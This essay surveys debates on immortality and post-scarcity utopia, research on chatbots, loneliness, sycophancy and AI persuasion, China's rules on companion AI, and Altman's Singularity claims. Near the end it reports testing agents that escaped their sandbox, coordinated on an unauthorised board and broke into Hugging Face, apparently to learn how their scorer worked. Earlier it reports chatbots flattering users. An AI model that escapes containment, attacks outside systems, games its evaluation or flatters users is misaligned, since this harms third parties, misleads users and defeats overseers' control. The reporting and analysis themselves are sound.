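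Vinge must have meant a looser kind of repetition. Once a mind's memory is full, it has to forget something to learn anything new. It might master the cello, forget how to play over the next thousand years and then take it up again as a beginner.

The mind must grow to avoid the loop, but Vinge also worried that the later mind might feel no kinship with the original, even though it would contain everything the original was.

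Landauer's estimate suggests a compromise that Vinge did not consider, in which people remember very long lives without gaining superhuman intelligence. At a billion bits for every seventy years, a million years of memories come to about 1.8 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard disk. The real figure may be far higher, because the estimate counts only what people can show that they remember, but the compromise would probably still be possible. Philosophers had been arguing for twenty years before Vinge's paper about whether a life that continued at the same level of understanding would be worth living.

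### Williams's argument and Fischer's reply

The English philosopher Bernard Williams opened the modern debate about immortality in 1973 with his essay "The Makropulos Case". The title comes from a play by Karel Čapek about Elina Makropulos, whose father, a sixteenth-century emperor's physician, tested an elixir of life on her. By Williams's count, she is 342 years old and has remained 42 for three centuries. Everything bores her, so she refuses another dose and dies.

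Williams thought her boredom was inevitable. Some desires, such as the desire for food or pain relief, matter only if a person is going to stay alive. Others, which he called categorical, give a person a reason to stay alive, such as wanting to finish a novel or see a daughter grow up. He argued that a person's character limits which categorical desires they can have, so in a long enough life everything that could make sense to someone of that character will already have happened, and they will have no reason left to go on.

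A change of character might supply new desires, but Williams also required that the endless life clearly be one's own and serve aims one has now. If the person living in the year 5000 cares about entirely different things, their contentment does not fulfill the hopes of the person who wanted to survive.

Vinge's argument has the same shape but different premises.

| | Williams | Vinge |
|---|---|---|
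| What might stay the same | A person's character | A mind's capacity |
| What goes wrong if it does | The person is bored and has no reason to live | The mind repeats itself, happily or not |
| How soon | Within about 300 years, in his example | After a few thousand years |
| What goes wrong if it changes | The later person lacks the aims that made survival worth wanting | The later mind contains the earlier one but may feel no kinship with it |
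| Conclusion | Endless life is not worth wanting | Endless life is worth asking for, but very strange |

The American philosopher John Martin Fischer replied to Williams in 1994 by dividing pleasures into two groups. Some are self-exhausting, such as climbing a mountain just to prove that one can. Others are repeatable if one spaces them out, such as good food, music, sex or prayer. In *Immortality and Boredom*, Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin (2014) added that Williams and his allies seem to picture life's projects as a library with a fixed number of books, which an immortal would eventually finish. But people keep writing novels, and people who have had many friends don't conclude that there is nothing left to get out of friendship.

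This is a good answer to Williams's claim that boredom is inevitable, but a weaker one to Vinge, because a life of well-spaced repeatable pleasures is a kind of tape loop. In The Splintered Mind's *Goldfish Pool Immortality* (2014), an old man watches carp that supposedly remember only thirty seconds, so each lap of the pool surprises them. With a bad enough memory, even meeting someone for the first time is a repeatable pleasure. Forgetting prevents the boredom Williams predicted by creating the repetition Vinge feared.

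It is unclear how bad Vinge's loop would be. Weeks and seasons already repeat, and few people value their lives less because of it. A loop a thousand years long would hold more variety than any life so far.

Changing too much may also be less of a problem than it seems. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin doubt that staying the same person requires a stable set of categorical desires. A forty-year-old woman shares few aims with the four-year-old she once was and may barely remember her, yet the child had good reason to want to grow up. Vinge's case is more extreme, but if the growth is slow, the person at each stage can recognise the previous one and want the next step.

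Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin argue that worthwhile projects never run out, and one of their main examples is the search for cures, since new viruses and bacteria keep appearing. An immortal doctor in the ordinary world would always have work. On the endpoint view, however, the superintelligence has finished that work or does it better than she can. Their reply can still appeal to pleasure, art and love, which may be enough, but it is stronger in a world that still has problems.

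Other philosophers worry that immortals would never get round to anything, because there would always be time later. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin answer that people cured of ageing could still die in accidents. They quote an estimate by the longevity researcher Steven Austad that people immune to ageing and disease would live 5,775 years on average. If the risk of a fatal accident stayed the same every year, half of them would die within about 4,000 years, roughly when Vinge expects the loop to set in, and a tenth would live past 13,000.

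That calculation assumes that roads and cliffs stay as dangerous as they are today. A superintelligence could make both safer, and if minds can be copied, as Vinge expects, a copy might survive a crash that killed the original. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin set aside lives that nothing can end because they think such lives are beyond reasonable hope, but the people Vinge describes would come close to having them. Even then, some opportunities would not last, because the pyramids will eventually crumble and a child takes its first steps only once.

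Gorman defends a weaker version of Williams's conclusion: some people with special psychological features might enjoy immortality, but nobody has good reason to gamble on being one of them. This is a strong argument against an elixir that nobody can stop taking. But Elina could stop, and so could someone whom doctors had cured of ageing, which makes the gamble much less risky. Mikel Burley's *Immortality and Meaning* (2009) proposes that neither side has firm grounds for its claims. That seems fair, since nobody is known to have lived much past 122.

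### Minds that copy and merge

Vinge expected superhuman minds to communicate at far higher bandwidths than speech allows, so that parts of one self could be copied, or merged with those of another, and a self could grow or shrink to suit the problem it was working on.

Law and morality assume that people stay separate individuals. If a man borrows money and then copies himself, both he and the copy remember signing for the loan. If only the one in the original body owes the money, anyone can escape a debt by copying himself and discarding the original. If both owe all of it, the copy starts life in debt for money he never got to spend. The rule of one person, one vote would also fail once somebody could make ten thousand copies of himself just before an election.

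Vinge concluded that the new era was too different to fit "the classical frame of good and evil", which he thought depended on isolated, unchanging minds with limited communication between them. He thought the era resembled people's happiest dreams, in which they have endless time and can truly know one another, but also his worst case, in which minds as capable as ours serve as components of larger ones.

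If minds could merge, the rules that depend on counting people would fail, including most of democracy and much of criminal law, but not all rules would. Pain would still be bad in a merged mind. Companies already merge, split and inherit one another's debts, and courts can handle this because legislators wrote rules for it.

Vinge thought that some ethics would survive. He paraphrased Good's "Meta-Golden Rule" as treating your inferiors as you would like your superiors to treat you, though he admitted that the benefit of following it was hard to explain. He also suggested that the bandwidth between minds might determine where one self ends and another begins. By that test, two minds that share every thought as it occurs would count as one.

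### Bostrom's Deep Utopia

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher best known for warning about superintelligence, assumes in *Deep Utopia* (2024) that its development goes well. He asks what people would live for in a "post-instrumental" condition, where no practical purpose requires human effort. Hammerton (2024), in a review of the book, explains its central distinction between shallow redundancy, in which machines do virtually all paid work, and deep redundancy, in which they are also better at almost everything people do for themselves.

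Under shallow redundancy, a running coach would lose her clients to an AI that coaches better at almost no cost. She would still run every morning to protect her heart, because nobody can do that for her. Smith makes the same point about Bill Gates, who doesn't need to work but still has to go to the gym.

Under deep redundancy, a woman would not need to exercise, because microscopic robots could condition her heart and legs while she slept. She would not need to study physiology either, because an AI could edit the knowledge into her brain. She might devote herself to her young son instead, but according to The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work, what's left*, Bostrom expects AI to become superhuman at child care too. If it does, wanting what is best for her son would give her a reason to let AI care for him.

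Deep redundancy removes every reason to do something for the sake of a result that a machine can supply directly. She can still run because she enjoys it, but a machine could also give her that enjoyment while she sat in an armchair, so in the end she has to want the running itself. She may still have a reason to care for her son, because he may want his mother rather than the best available carer, and no machine can be his mother. As with the friendships Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin describe, the relationship is with a particular person.

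Bostrom thinks shallow redundancy is the easier problem. He proposes a culture of leisure that educates people for conversation, art, sport, spirituality and the enjoyment of nature. The evidence partly supports him. Unemployed people are on average much less satisfied with their lives than people in work, but Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb found in 2014 that long-unemployed Germans became markedly more satisfied when they reached retirement, although they still had no job. Much of the misery of unemployment therefore seems to come from failing to do what others expect. If nobody expected anyone to work, that part of the misery might disappear.

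### What he thinks survives

For deep redundancy, Bostrom has a series of answers for people with increasingly strict standards, which Scott Alexander sets out in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*. The technology could give anyone safe and varied bliss at will, and even a feeling of profound meaning. Many people would regard that as cheating, so the later answers add conditions:

- Those who want their happiness to be about something real can appreciate art and scientific truths, with enhanced minds if they like. Profound works might run out, but tea does not. Bostrom reckons that the 162,330th cup, on one's 200th birthday, may be worth as much as one drunk a century earlier.
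- Those who want a chance of failure can play games or climb Everest. A helicopter already spares climbers much of the effort, and they decline it because riding up would not count.
- Those who want to make a difference to others could have a friend who pledges to be sad unless they reach the summit, or could compete for a team their community cares about.
- Those who find such arrangements artificial can turn to ritual. Nobody can send a robot to fast on Yom Kippur in their place, and only her descendants can honour a grandmother's wish that they remember her.

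Bostrom also defends a theory on which such lives can be meaningful. According to Hammerton, the philosopher Thaddeus Metz holds that a meaningful life must be directed towards the good in a way that produces value, which people cannot do if all their efforts are redundant. Bostrom asks why loving and appreciating the good would not be enough, and a deep utopia would offer more good to love than the present world does.

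Hammerton thinks this theory deserves a place among its rivals but complains that Bostrom does not defend it against them. He also points out that if life in utopia is short of meaning but full of beauty and pleasure, we need a way to judge how much beauty makes up for the missing meaning, and Bostrom does not provide one. Overcoming Bias' *Bostrom’s Deep Utopia* quotes another reviewer with a similar objection, that the book surveys possible answers but avoids the harder task of making predictions.

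Astral Codex Ten raises more concrete objections. Weightlifting is exciting because nobody fully understands talent or training. If a computer could use an athlete's genes and schedule to predict exactly what they would lift in two years, the contest would reward only obedience to the schedule. If people had robot bodies, the richest competitor would buy the best one. Religion faces a similar problem, because a sufficiently intelligent mind might find out which religion is true, or that none is, and leave no room for faith.

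The point about sport is probably too pessimistic. Computers have beaten the best human chess players since the 1990s, and ratings predict the results of most lopsided games, but people still play against opponents of about their own strength. The Economist expects revenue from e-sports, at which computers can comfortably beat people, to reach nearly $11 billion by 2032. Chess might become pointless if every player could install a grandmaster's skill overnight, unless players agreed not to.

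Bostrom suggests in passing that there could be zones where utopia is suspended, so that a climber who falls really dies. Alexander likes this idea better than the main answers. He asks what should happen when someone lying in a crevasse changes their mind and calls for help, and whether the law should allow zones where nobody comes. That dispute is political, and he thinks politics, which Bostrom barely discusses, could give people in utopia something to do. He also complains that none of the several stories in Bostrom's book is set in the utopia, though he doubts he could write one himself.

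### Yudkowsky's rules for an interesting future

George Orwell had made a similar complaint in 1943, that writers cannot describe a happy world anyone would want to live in. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone, took this as a design problem in a series of essays he called Fun Theory (2008–2009). He started from the observation that people who buy video games are paying for difficult tasks. If even their entertainment takes effort, a world in which machines do everything is not what they want. His proposals include these:

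- Novelty should mean learning something, so minds should grow. A child soon exhausts noughts and crosses, but an adult can play chess.
- Life should improve gradually. People get used to whatever they have, and someone who received everything on the first day would have nothing to look forward to.
- A superintelligence should set stable background rules and then mostly leave people alone, so that their own choices decide how their lives go.
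- People should not face every possible option. A climber who has to refuse a free lift to the summit every ten metres is on a worse mountain.

Yudkowsky also defended boredom. A mind without it might find the single best experience and repeat it forever, which he considered a terrible waste of a future. He therefore disagrees with one of Bostrom's suggestions, that people who run out of art could adjust what they find interesting. Yudkowsky would rather change the world, because he thinks the capacity to get bored is part of what is worth preserving.

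The theory depends on growth, which has limits. A brain that grew by 1 per cent a year would need more atoms after 10,000 years than the Milky Way contains. Growth by a constant amount each year could last far longer, but it would eventually stop too, leaving the mind with the fixed capacity that Vinge worried about. Someone would also have to choose the background rules and decide which options to withhold, and people who disagreed with the choice would have a serious grievance against whoever made it.

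Kelly, the protopian, rejects utopia altogether. He told Gilman that paradise would bore him because there would be nothing left to do. The futurist Chace also prefers Kelly's steady, imperfect progress to Bostrom's utopia. He writes that every challenge people have met so far has revealed several new ones, though he grants that the past is an unreliable guide.

Kelly's boredom shows only that he would not like paradise, not that it is impossible, and the technology Bostrom describes could change what he likes. Wanting problems to solve also does not justify keeping the worst ones, such as malaria, to give doctors something to do. But Kelly only needs enough left to do, and Yudkowsky's rules are meant to provide that without the disasters.

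### New problems or old ones

Boredom is an old problem, unlike the ones Newitz expected great inventions to bring, which earlier people could not have imagined. Lucretius warned Romans in the first century BC that a longer life would bring them nothing new, and Keynes saw that abundance would leave people with the question of how to live. Aristocrats have had that problem for centuries, while scarcity kept everyone else too busy to share it. Shallow redundancy would spread it to the whole population.

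Deep redundancy, in which technology removes even the need to do one's own learning and exercise, is newer. However rich people became, they still had to do these things themselves. When King Ptolemy asked for a shorter way to learn geometry, Euclid is supposed to have told him that there was no royal road. Nobody has ever lived with deep redundancy, although Bostrom has imagined it. Copying and merging minds is the closest match for Newitz's description. Philosophers have discussed such cases for centuries, but no court or parliament has had to deal with one, and existing rules would immediately give absurd answers.

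Most of these troubles are mild beside the ones they would replace. A parent who has lost a child to malaria would gladly swap grief for too much free time. Defenders of the endpoint view still have to explain how a superintelligence would solve these troubles, rather than just make people stop noticing them, which it could easily do. It could edit people's brains so that every cup of tea delighted them and their lives felt full of purpose. Someone who thinks a life is good whenever it feels good and meaningful can accept this as a solution and consistently hold the endpoint view. But if people can feel fulfilled and be wrong about it, the editing would only hide the problem.

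## Machines as company and as persuaders

Bostrom's deep utopia is still imaginary, but chatbots have already taken over some of what people do for each other. Hundreds of millions of people talk to one every week. Some treat it as a friend, and many ask it questions they would once have asked a colleague. Chatbots can also change people's minds. Researchers can therefore run experiments to test whether a powerful invention creates new problems between people. Most of the results are early, though, and an earlier study of a new communication tool gives good reason to treat them with caution.

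### The Internet paradox

In 1995 Robert Kraut and other researchers at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh began giving computers, internet connections and email accounts to families who had no internet at home. They tracked how much each person went online, and surveyed everyone about their social lives and moods at the start and again one to two years later. *Internet paradox* (1998) reported the first results, from 169 people in 73 households. It found that people who used the internet more came to talk less with their families, have smaller social circles, and feel more depressed and lonely. The researchers called this a paradox because people used the internet heavily to communicate, and communicating usually does people good.

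The effects were small. The New York Times reported that each hour a week online was associated with a rise of about 1 per cent on the depression scale and 0.4 per cent on the loneliness scale, and with the loss of 2.7 people from an average social circle of 66. Its headline was "Sad, Lonely World Discovered in Cyberspace". According to a commentary from Harvard's Belfer Center, everyone involved had expected a glowing report.

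In *Internet Paradox Revisited* (2002), the team followed 208 of the original participants for three years, including some left out of the first analysis because they had missed a survey, and found that most of the harm had faded. The team also surveyed 406 people who had bought a new computer or television in 1998–99. In that group, internet use was generally associated with more communication, social involvement and well-being. Extraverts and people with plenty of support gained the most, while introverts and people with little support tended to do worse.

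The change has at least two explanations. In 1995 few of the participants' friends had email, so time online was mostly time away from them, but by 1998 many more people were online. The original result may also have been partly due to who happened to take part. The study had no comparison group of families without the internet, and many of the heaviest users were teenagers, whose social circles often shrink when they leave school.

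An early warning like this can show that a harm is worth watching and who may be most exposed to it, but not whether it will last, because the first users are novices, the tool is still changing and most of their friends don't have it yet. The later, more reassuring findings were also limited, since they covered only the internet of the late 1990s, before social media and smartphones.

### Chatbots and loneliness

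The Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI ran a four-week experiment on chatbots and loneliness, described in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups. The groups combined three kinds of chatbot (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) with three kinds of conversation (personal topics, impersonal topics or anything the person liked).

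On average, participants ended the month very slightly less lonely, with a coefficient of −0.02 on a scale from 1 to 4, and they socialised slightly less with other people. Nobody can tell whether the chatbot caused either change, because every group used a chatbot.

People who talked to the chatbot for longer ended the month lonelier, less sociable and more dependent on it, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk, so some may have chatted more because they were getting lonelier for other reasons. People who form strong attachments and people who avoid their own emotions became lonelier than others, and people who saw the chatbot as a friend socialised less. Both voices were associated with less loneliness than text at ordinary levels of use, but this advantage shrank among heavy users. Personal conversations left people slightly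 lonelier than open-ended ones, though less dependent on the chatbot.

Other trials did include comparison groups, and their results conflict:

- In a seven-day study, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) found that people felt less lonely after every daily session with a chatbot. Loneliness also fell in the control group, probably because of the way the study repeated its questions, but on most days the chatbot users were still less lonely after their session than the control group was.
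- Sixty older people living alone took part in a two-month study of a care robot that uses AI. The thirty who received one became less lonely, isolated and depressed relative to the thirty who did not, according to *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness*. The same review describes other robot studies that found no clear benefit.
- Researchers assigned 183 people either to chat every day with Replika, a popular companion app, or to play word games. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes the design. After 21 days the chatbot had made no overall difference to loneliness or human relationships. The word games also turned out to be more habit-forming, as *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) notes.

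The newest trial looked instead at what happens when people stop using AI assistants. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for two weeks or, in the control group, for one day. Software blocked more than thirty assistants. Kraut, who had led the Internet paradox study, co-wrote the paper.

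Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the control group. That would move an average person from the 50th to about the 46th percentile of loneliness, a difference few people would notice. People in the two-week group also met more people in person and felt better supported, and they worked about as much as before. Their general well-being and mood did not improve. Among the 442 people who answered a follow-up survey two weeks after the trial, the gap in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations.

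Few of these people had been using ChatGPT as a friend. Relationships and personal reflection made up only 3.2 per cent of the conversations the researchers collected, and 84 per cent of participants used it mainly to get things done. Some said that when they went without it, they asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help. Someone who asks a chatbot about a spreadsheet misses the conversation that might have come from asking a colleague.

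The trial has weaknesses. Participants knew they had given up AI, which may have affected their answers or prompted them to make plans with friends. In 42 per cent of the answers about social life, participants reported little or no change. But random assignment makes the trial better evidence of cause than the 1998 study.

Heavier use of chatbots for company may displace more human contact. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who kept up intense use reported lower well-being, mainly because they spent less time with other people. The links were weak, and the researchers measured chatbot use and human contact in the same follow-up survey, so losing touch with friends may have led people to the chatbot rather than the reverse.

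These results are consistent if the effect depends on what the machine replaces. The thirty older people living alone had little company for a robot to replace. The ChatGPT users with jobs and friends had more, and they regained some of it when they stopped using ChatGPT.

The harm that Kraut found in the 1990s may have faded because more of people's friends came online. Harm from chatbots is less likely to fade this way, since a chatbot does not put anyone in touch with another person. If everyone at an office asks a chatbot, nobody expects questions from colleagues anymore. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer gained more from giving it up, the opposite of what one would expect if users gradually adapted. However, they chose when to open their accounts, so they may have differed from newer users in other ways.

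### Chatbots that agree too readily

AI researchers call a chatbot's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily "sycophancy". In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 11 AI models thousands of requests for advice and descriptions of bad behaviour. The models approved of what the user had done or planned to do 49 per cent more often than people did. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of cases.

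The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people to see how such replies affect people. In two, participants imagined being the person at fault in a quarrel and read either a reply that approved of their behaviour or one that did not. In the third, participants discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds.

| Experiment | Participants | Rise in feeling "in the right" | Fall in willingness to mend the quarrel |
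|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, friendly or neutral wording | 804 | 62% | 28% |
| Imagined quarrel, adviser labelled human or AI | 801 | 43% | 21% |
| Real quarrel, live chat | 800 | 25% | 10% |

The percentages compare people who got approving replies with people who got disapproving ones. Some participants also wrote to the other person in the quarrel. Of these, half of those who had received approval apologised or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of those who had received disapproval. A friendlier tone made no difference to how people judged the quarrel. People trusted advice less when they thought it came from an AI, but it influenced them just as much.

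Cheng and colleagues had no neutral chatbot for comparison, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. Some of the gap may therefore exist because the disapproving chatbot made people more contrite than they would have been without advice. They measured what people intended to do after a single reply or conversation, and all the participants were in the United States. The smaller effect on real quarrels is the better guide to ordinary life, where people know the history and have already made up their minds about much of it.

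Participants rated the flattering replies as better and were 13 per cent more willing to use that chatbot again. A company that trains its models on users' ratings will therefore tend to make them flatter users, even without intending to. The users lose something too, but the people they never apologise to had no part in the choice, like the wife of Fleming's Mr X.

### AI against debate champions and canvassers

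Until recently, the best persuaders were human. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested whether that is still true in four experiments with 6,923 listeners and 18,978 typed conversations. Several of the researchers work for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

In the first three experiments, each listener rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted for about 14 minutes with a partner who argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. Nobody told the listeners whether the partner was a person or an AI. A control group talked to a chatbot about something unrelated to politics. The table gives the shift in agreement relative to the control group.

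| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The expert debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid research time and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers then coached 43 of them for about eight more hours, showing them how their earlier conversations had gone and what the AI would have written in their place. The coached debaters still trailed the AI by about 4 points.

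When the researchers cut the AI's replies to human length and delayed them to human speed, it lost its lead and did exactly as well as the coached debaters. It normally sent replies of about 294 words in under a second, whereas debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. Most of its advantage seems to come from the number of checkable claims it can fit into a conversation. It made about 37 per conversation without these limits, and about 12 when the researchers slowed it down. Across the 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners were also nearly as likely to suspect an honest partner of making things up as a dishonest one.

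In the fourth experiment, the AI and 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children asked people to give the charity part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control conversation, the canvassers raised about 7 pence more per person and the AI about 21 pence more. The canvassers earned £140 an hour, so a ten-minute conversation cost about £23, while a chatbot can hold the same conversation for pennies.

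The effects mostly faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed the listeners again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, neither group had a detectable effect after four and a half months.

The setting also suited the AI. The researchers paid the listeners to have a typed conversation with a stranger, and the human persuaders could not paste in prepared text. Debaters and canvassers normally speak, and canvassers can see when someone is about to close the door. A friend or a family doctor may be harder for an AI to beat than a stranger. But the setting is not artificial, because political campaigns already send enormous numbers of text messages.

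### China's rules on human-like AI

Rules for AI services that imitate human company took effect in China on 15 July 2026. Five government agencies had published them in April, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). IAPP's *China's new AI rules* explains that companion apps had raised fears of emotional dependence, manipulation and psychological harm, particularly among children and older people, and that earlier Chinese rules on AI mainly covered content, algorithms and data.

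Article 13 requires providers to promptly identify and respond to risks to users' safety. Article 19 requires them to give users a convenient way to leave a conversation, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanized Interactive Services of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A December 2025 draft also told providers not to make replacing social contact a design goal and to remind people to take a break after two hours of continuous use.

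After less than three months, nobody knows how well the rules work, but they already look too narrow to address some of the problems in the experiments. Tech Jack Solutions' *China Sets July 15 Deadline for Companion AI Compliance* (2026), from a small commercial site, reports that the final version leaves out customer-service bots and productivity tools. If so, the rules would not cover the kind of use that made ChatGPT users slightly lonelier in the American trial, where most people wanted help with tasks. An easy exit also does little against flattery, because people who enjoy being flattered don't want to leave.

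### What people foresaw, and what may get worse

People foresaw some of this long before they could build such machines. In Plato's *Gorgias*, from the fourth century BC, a teacher of rhetoric boasts that a good speaker could beat a doctor in a contest to become the city's physician. Socrates replies that rhetoric is a form of flattery. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a therapist by turning people's statements into questions. His secretary, who had watched him build it, asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. He spent much of his later career warning against giving machines such a role.

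The loss of company through ordinary office use of AI better matches Newitz's unexpected problems. Zhao and colleagues began with two plausible predictions: that AI would free time for friends, or that it would replace the conversations people have while getting things done. Only an experiment could have settled which effect was stronger. The problem may well grow as AI improves, because a better assistant leaves fewer reasons to ask a person. But the present effect is small, and people who notice it can call a friend.

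Crude flattery may fade. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update after users complained that it praised everything they wrote. Subtle flattery is harder to remove because participants in the quarrel experiments often described the flattering chatbot as "objective" or "fair". A more capable model could give better advice or more convincing flattery, depending on whether its developer rewards it for helping people or for pleasing them.

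Reading speed limits how much an AI can persuade by writing more. A 294-word reply takes more than a minute to read, so an AI that already writes faster than people can read gains little from extra speed. Word for word, the AI was only as persuasive as a coached debater, and nobody knows how much more persuasive a given number of words could become. Repetition may matter more. One conversation loses most of its effect within months, but a chatbot that someone consults every day could easily renew the effect, and no experiment has tested that over a long period. If rival campaigns use the same system, their advantages may cancel out, but the company that supplies it can still decide which positions it will argue for.

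## Altman's claim that the Singularity has begun, and the politics of 2026

OpenAI makes the most widely used of these chatbots, and its head, Sam Altman, has twice announced that the Singularity is under way. He first did so in June 2025, in an essay called *The Gentle Singularity*. He wrote that humanity was already "past the event horizon", the boundary around a black hole beyond which nothing can return, and tried to explain why daily life still looked so normal.

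### Wonders that become routine

Altman argues that people quickly get used to each new ability. Someone who is amazed that an AI can write a beautiful paragraph soon wonders when it will write a beautiful novel. "This is how the singularity goes: wonders become routine, and then table stakes," he writes, meaning the least that anyone expects. He describes progress as an exponential curve that always looks vertical ahead and flat behind, so people living through it never notice a break.

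But as Kelly noted, no point on such a curve stands out, so the curve gives Altman no reason to date the Singularity's start to 2025.

Altman thinks that shortages of intelligence and energy have been the main limits on human progress, a simpler picture than Amodei's five limits. He expects both to become abundant in the 2030s. With "good governance", people could then in theory have anything else. He mentions governance only in brackets, but he sketches a plan. He wants developers first to solve the alignment problem, which he defines as guaranteeing that AI systems act towards what people collectively want in the long term. Social media feeds fail this test because they keep people scrolling against their long-term preferences. Developers should then make superintelligence cheap and widely available, without letting any person, company or country control too much of it. Users would have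 a lot of freedom within "broad bounds" set by society.

Altman holds the threshold view. He expects whole classes of jobs to disappear, some things to "go really wrong", and people to find new things to want. He is confident that people will adapt, and cites the change in jobs after the industrial revolution. That example is less comforting than he suggests, since many British handloom weavers never recovered.

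Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, criticised the essay in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*. He argues that the two parts of the plan conflict. If every AI system acts on what people collectively want, individual users have little freedom to direct their own, and somebody has to decide what the collective wants. He also thinks Altman sets a low bar by promising that people in the 2030s will still love their families, play games and swim in lakes, which people already did in 1000 BC.

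The conflict could be manageable. Laws already leave people free within limits they have set collectively, and AI systems could do the same. But the outcome would depend on who sets the limits, and Altman says only that the world should start discussing this soon.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could carry out cyberattacks. The agents were supposed to stay inside a sealed environment, but they reached the open internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible.

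METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents that should have been working in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought the attack served mainly to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

Days after OpenAI's disclosure, Altman told the Relentless podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity." He expected it to be "hugely positive". *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Elon Musk agreed that the Singularity had begun. Brian Jackson of the consultancy Info-Tech Research Group disagreed, telling Quiroz-Gutierrez that in a real Singularity the AI would also set its own goals and sustain itself. He said these agents were trying to complete a task that people had given them, and OpenAI could still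 shut them down.

In *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*, a reply from the University of Sydney, Riemer and Peter (2026) argue that today's models lack two features of Vinge's definition of the Singularity. They say the models do not repeatedly improve themselves and are not more intelligent than humans.

Training sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and using the model doesn't change them. The model that broke into Hugging Face therefore learned nothing from doing so. People have to start another training run to get a smarter one. Riemer and Peter also deny that human and machine intelligence can be placed on a single scale. AI can draft a contract better than almost anyone and fail at things any child can do, so they think it makes no sense to ask whether humans or machines are more intelligent.

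They are right about the parameters, but Good's argument requires only a machine that can design a better one, and a model with fixed parameters could do that. The argument also doesn't require intelligence to be a single scale, because an intelligence explosion could start once machines were better than people at AI research, even if they remained clumsy at everything else.

Riemer and Peter are more convincing about the break-in, which they call a failure of OpenAI's security. In their view, describing an agent as "going rogue" blames the technology and excuses the company. Still, nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face or to organise themselves. The incident shows that a developer can lose control of its agents for several days, but it is weak evidence about whether machines now drive technical progress.

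### How much AI research AI does

Anthropic published better evidence on that question on 17 September, in figures about its own work in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The figures use Epoch AI's scale of automation, which Mint explains in *AI's role in building AI surging?* At the lowest level, AL0, AI plays no part in a task. At AL3 it does large parts of the task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", meaning it can complete most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At AL5 it finds the problem, solves it and puts the solution into use without human help.

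In August 2026 Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. It operated at AL3 or above on more than 90 per cent of the work, and did none of it at AL5.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology site, describes how Anthropic built the index. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records for July, including messages between staff, and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude then studied how staff did the tasks, and a separate copy of Claude rated how automated each kind of task was. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to judge AI's work and the lack of a standard method.

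The scale can also make a modest improvement look like a leap. If Claude did a little under half of many tasks in February and a little over half in August, a large share of the work could move from AL3 to AL4 at once. The index is useful for tracking how people and machines divide the work, but it does not show how much faster the work gets done.

Amdahl's law gives a rough idea of that. Suppose the index matched the time each kind of task takes, which Anthropic doesn't claim. If Claude did its 26 per cent instantly and nothing else changed, the work would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/(1 − 0.26)). To double the pace, the other 74 per cent would also have to go about one and a half times as fast. Experiments need computer chips as well as labour, and the index doesn't count chips.

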